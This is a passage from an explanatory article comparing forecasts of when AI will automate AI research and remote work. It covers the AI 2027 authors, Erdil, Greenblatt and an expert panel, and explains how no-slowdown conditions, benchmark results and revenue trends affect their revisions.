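A reader also cannot turn an AC date into a TED-AI date by adding the time the forecaster expects between them. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, so the medians of two milestones are usually further apart than the median time between them. Greenblatt, for example, expects TED-AI about 1.75 years after AI takes the lead in AI research, if that happens before 2035, but his medians for the two are about 3.5 years apart.

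### Dates that assume no slowdown

Until August 2026, the group had also left open what pace of AI development its forecasts were based on. They now give the date a milestone will arrive if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That condition would not be met if a government restricted training or a company stopped for safety reasons.

The AI Futures Project admits that it had not been very clear about this before then. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group doesn't say which forecasters assumed this, so the August dates may have moved slightly earlier partly because of the condition, as well as because of new evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic, at least, had attached a similar condition to their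 SC dates in April 2025.

The condition most affects forecasts with long tails. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown severe enough to prevent an AC for a decade. The overall chance of an AC by any date in that decade is then 70% of the conditional chance, so the overall median is the date by which the conditional chance reaches 71%. Halstead gave conditional chances of 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, his overall median is late 2032, nearly four years after the January 2029 median he published. Kokotajlo's forecast is much narrower, so the same calculation moves his median only from November 2027 to early 2029.

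This became a practical issue in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Two weeks is negligible for a forecast with an 80% interval of several years. A six-month pause at the leading company would matter, and would also make the forecasts harder to score. If no company has an AC by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo could fairly say that his condition wasn't met, but a critic could fairly reply that the AC wouldn't have arrived anyway. One reasonable rule would be to extend the deadline by the time the leading company lost.

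The group made the change because it considered a conditional forecast more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. That is defensible for a technical forecast, and the August model simulates the leading company's training runs, which lets the group estimate the effects of a policy limiting computing power. A conditional forecast is less helpful to someone who wants to know when remote jobs will actually disappear.

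Erdil's forecast has no such condition. The slowdown in revenue growth he forecasts could have any cause, including regulation, and he never separated the causes. Comparing his 2045 date with one from August 2026 or later exaggerates the disagreement, because only his allows for political delays. Greenblatt's forecasts fall in between. He wrote that they "mostly? probably?" leave out aggressive policies to slow AI down but include ordinary regulatory obstacles, and that this might be a mistake.

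### The gap in years

The table compares Erdil's date for remote work with the AI 2027 authors' dates for AGI, which the group defines as TED-AI. The 2023 entries for Kokotajlo and Erdil are their answers to Habryka's question about remote jobs. Lifland wasn't part of that conversation, so his first entry is the AGI median he gave in January 2024. The gaps are calculated by treating a date given only as a year as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does, and by counting Erdil's twenty years from April 2025.

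| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Erdil | Kokotajlo to Erdil | Lifland to Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2027 | 2038 | 2063 | 36 years | 25 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2045 | 17 years | 14 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 2045 (no new date) | 14 years | 10 years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | 2045 (no new date) | 16 years | 12 years |

Between November 2023 and April 2025, the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts shrank by 19 years. Erdil moved his date 18 years earlier, even though his new milestone was stricter, and Kokotajlo moved his about one year later.

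After April 2025, the gap in the table changes only when Kokotajlo or Lifland revises a forecast, because Erdil published no new date for remote work. The gap narrowed in 2025 because they came to expect slower AI progress, and widened in 2026 when they became more optimistic about the pace. Erdil had said nothing to suggest that the camps were converging, though someone who saw only the January 2026 figures might have concluded that they were.

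The gap also looks different as a ratio, which fell and then partly recovered. In November 2023 Erdil expected to wait forty years and Kokotajlo four, a ratio of ten. The ratio was about six in April 2025, four in January 2026 and six again in April 2026.

A new date from Erdil could easily matter more than all the later movement in the table. If he still says "about twenty years", his date moves a year later with each year that passes, and in April 2026 it was 17 years after Kokotajlo's. If Nvidia's revenue doubles once more before his 30% slowdown starts, his revenue method gives 2040, which is 11 years after Kokotajlo's April date. If he accepted $2 trillion of revenue as enough, instead of $20 trillion, the method would give about 2030, close to Kokotajlo's date.

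The November 2026 update widened the gap again. The group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A forecaster in the middle of that range has a date about 17 years earlier than Erdil's, as Kokotajlo did in April 2025. If Lifland is also near the middle, his gap with Erdil has grown from ten years to about 17 since January. But the group also described TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which brings its wording closer to Erdil's.

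### What other forecasters did

In April 2026, FutureSearch checked whether the AI 2027 authors were alone in revising their forecasts. If they were, the revisions might reflect their models more than AI itself. FutureSearch charted forecasters who had published at least two AGI forecasts with specific dates and some measure of uncertainty. The chart includes Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Greenblatt, Cotra, Erdil, Besiroglu and the forecasting site Metaculus.

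Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Besiroglu was one of the exceptions. Most revisions during 2025 were to later dates, including those by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, moved earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a revision moved to an earlier date.

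The pattern is real but depends on some generous choices. The LessWrong version, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), says that the chart rounds every forecast to one of four dates and that its author had to guess many of the 80% intervals. The post counts anything close to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable" as AGI, and concedes that it's very debatable whether a superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work both qualify.

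Looking only at "everybody who revised" also creates a selection effect, because people whose views haven't changed have little reason to publish. Erdil was silent in 2026, so he doesn't count against the pattern, but he might have if he had spoken. The forecasters also aren't independent, because Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt's views for his revisions in both August 2025 and August 2026.

Greenblatt's revision is consistent with the chart. In February 2026 he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. Two successive generations of models had exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AIs complete software projects that would take people months, provided that the AIs could easily check their own work. He had expected AIs to manage tasks about four times as long on such projects as on METR's suite, but they managed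 tasks around twenty times as long.

His forecast was still much later than Kokotajlo's. His median for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020, was early 2031. Adding the 3.5 years between his medians puts TED-AI in about mid-2034, five years later than Kokotajlo's date that April. One of his reasons was that AI's taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. The two read the same evidence, discuss it with each other and revised their forecasts in the same direction within weeks.

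Redwood Research's post also gives newer dates for Cotra, the third participant in the 2023 dialogue. Her median was early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in production, which Greenblatt compares with his own milestone that includes manufacturing. In 2023 she had expected AI to be able to do 99% of remote jobs in about 2036. The milestones don't match, because parity requires only that AIs as a group be worth more than the people. Even so, the gap between her and Kokotajlo appears to have shrunk to about three years, from nine in 2023. The forecasts of these two, who trusted the same kind of model, have converged much more with each other than with Erdil's.

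Wiblin's shift was smaller. In July 2026 he said the year's evidence had shortened his timelines by about one year, which he thought was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely.

A much larger panel gives far later dates than any of these forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The survey's definition of AGI is close to the automation of remote work. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

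The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

These medians leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' overall median is around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. This date is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions. Erdil's 2045 is about 12 years earlier. He also gave a 30% chance of full automation by 2035, whereas the panel's answers imply only about 20% by 2039.

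So Erdil's timelines fall between those of the AI 2027 authors and those of the typical expert on the panel. He had described his position similarly, saying that most people would consider his timelines quite aggressive, even though most people in AI have much shorter ones. He noted that the economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be more than a century away.

The panel also came to see AI as somewhat more important. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. FutureSearch's chart moved in the same direction, but the change in the panel's ratings is small, and three-quarters of those who answered twice stayed within one point of their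 first answer.

### Why the same evidence doesn't close the gap

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains and tracks AI progress, began asking people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. It collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so organisations linked to both camps worked on the analysis.

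| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group that expected it later was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

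A result like this gives neither side much reason to move, and a short calculation shows why. The odds on a hypothesis change according to

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Erdil gives full automation a 30% chance by 2035, or odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not automation comes by then would leave his forecast at 30%. Evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if it does come by then as if it doesn't would raise his forecast to 34%. To bring his median forward to 2035, he would need evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely. Rapid progress on benchmarks isn't such evidence if he would have expected it anyway.

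Epoch AI points out that a person can have long timelines without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, if they think the scores are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI. It considers how much weight to give benchmarks a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

Lifland and Erdil emphasized different evidence when they revised their forecasts. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, close to Erdil's in 2023. In July 2022 he moved it to about 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, partly because scores on RE-Bench were higher than he would have guessed. Erdil also revised his forecast, but he called AI companies' revenue the most informative evidence.

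Lifland doesn't take benchmarks at face value. His April 2025 model allowed about 43 months for the gaps between mastering RE-Bench and being a superhuman coder. Erdil doubts that you can judge how close a system is to doing most people's jobs from how impressive it is on such tests, which would make an estimate in months unreliable even if it carefully accounted for every gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is closer to Erdil's position. Its experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and its superforecasters by 2028. Both groups put AGI about twenty years later, at 2050 and 2047 respectively. The software forecasts may prove too cautious, because the medians for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed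 in May. But even if AI manages eight-hour tasks well before 2030, a panellist could still put AGI around 2050 by arguing that real jobs are much harder.

Nobody has a good measure of that. Wiblin distinguishes clean tasks, which are well specified and easy to check, from messy ones. His main examples of messy work are two small businesses that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The AI running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also invented a floor plan for an official application, bought 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them, and let the bank balance fall from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of month-long projects in fields such as product management, the best model met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

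Wiblin thought the agents had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", and both camps can cite this as evidence. Lifland can say that messy work is improving after a delay, as coding did. Erdil can say that the AIs handle the separate steps but still can't run the business. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is shrinking, and Wiblin says no existing evaluation can measure this. It's also unclear how much training on tasks with checkable answers improves AI at other tasks. More of this training could make AI better at ordinary jobs too, or it could make AI superhuman at programming but leave it mediocre at management.

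The forecasters also differ over how much time to allow for unforeseen problems. In the 2023 dialogue, as Habryka summarised it, Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that such an allowance makes no sense for a trend, since nobody who sees decades of steady improvement in chips halves the projected rate in case something goes wrong. He conceded that he had been wrong to assume AI companies would take the fastest route to AGI, but thought this would mean a delay of only a few years. Lifland now includes such an allowance in his own forecasts, though more data on AI's recent progress won't settle how large it should be.

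Revenue ought to be different, because Erdil himself chose it as the trend to follow and it was the AI Digest forecasters' biggest miss. They underestimated it despite being more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue only to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

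Even so, two years of fast growth isn't enough to distinguish Erdil's slow path from a fast one. Suppose spending on Nvidia's AI chips started at $100 billion in mid-2024 and first doubled in a year. It would reach $400 billion in mid-2026 with no slowdown, and about five months later, near the end of that year, with Erdil's 30% slowdown. Nvidia's annualized data-centre revenue was $430 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it is months ahead of his path. The two paths separate at the next doubling, to $800 billion, which comes in mid-2027 without a slowdown but not until the end of 2028 on Erdil's path.
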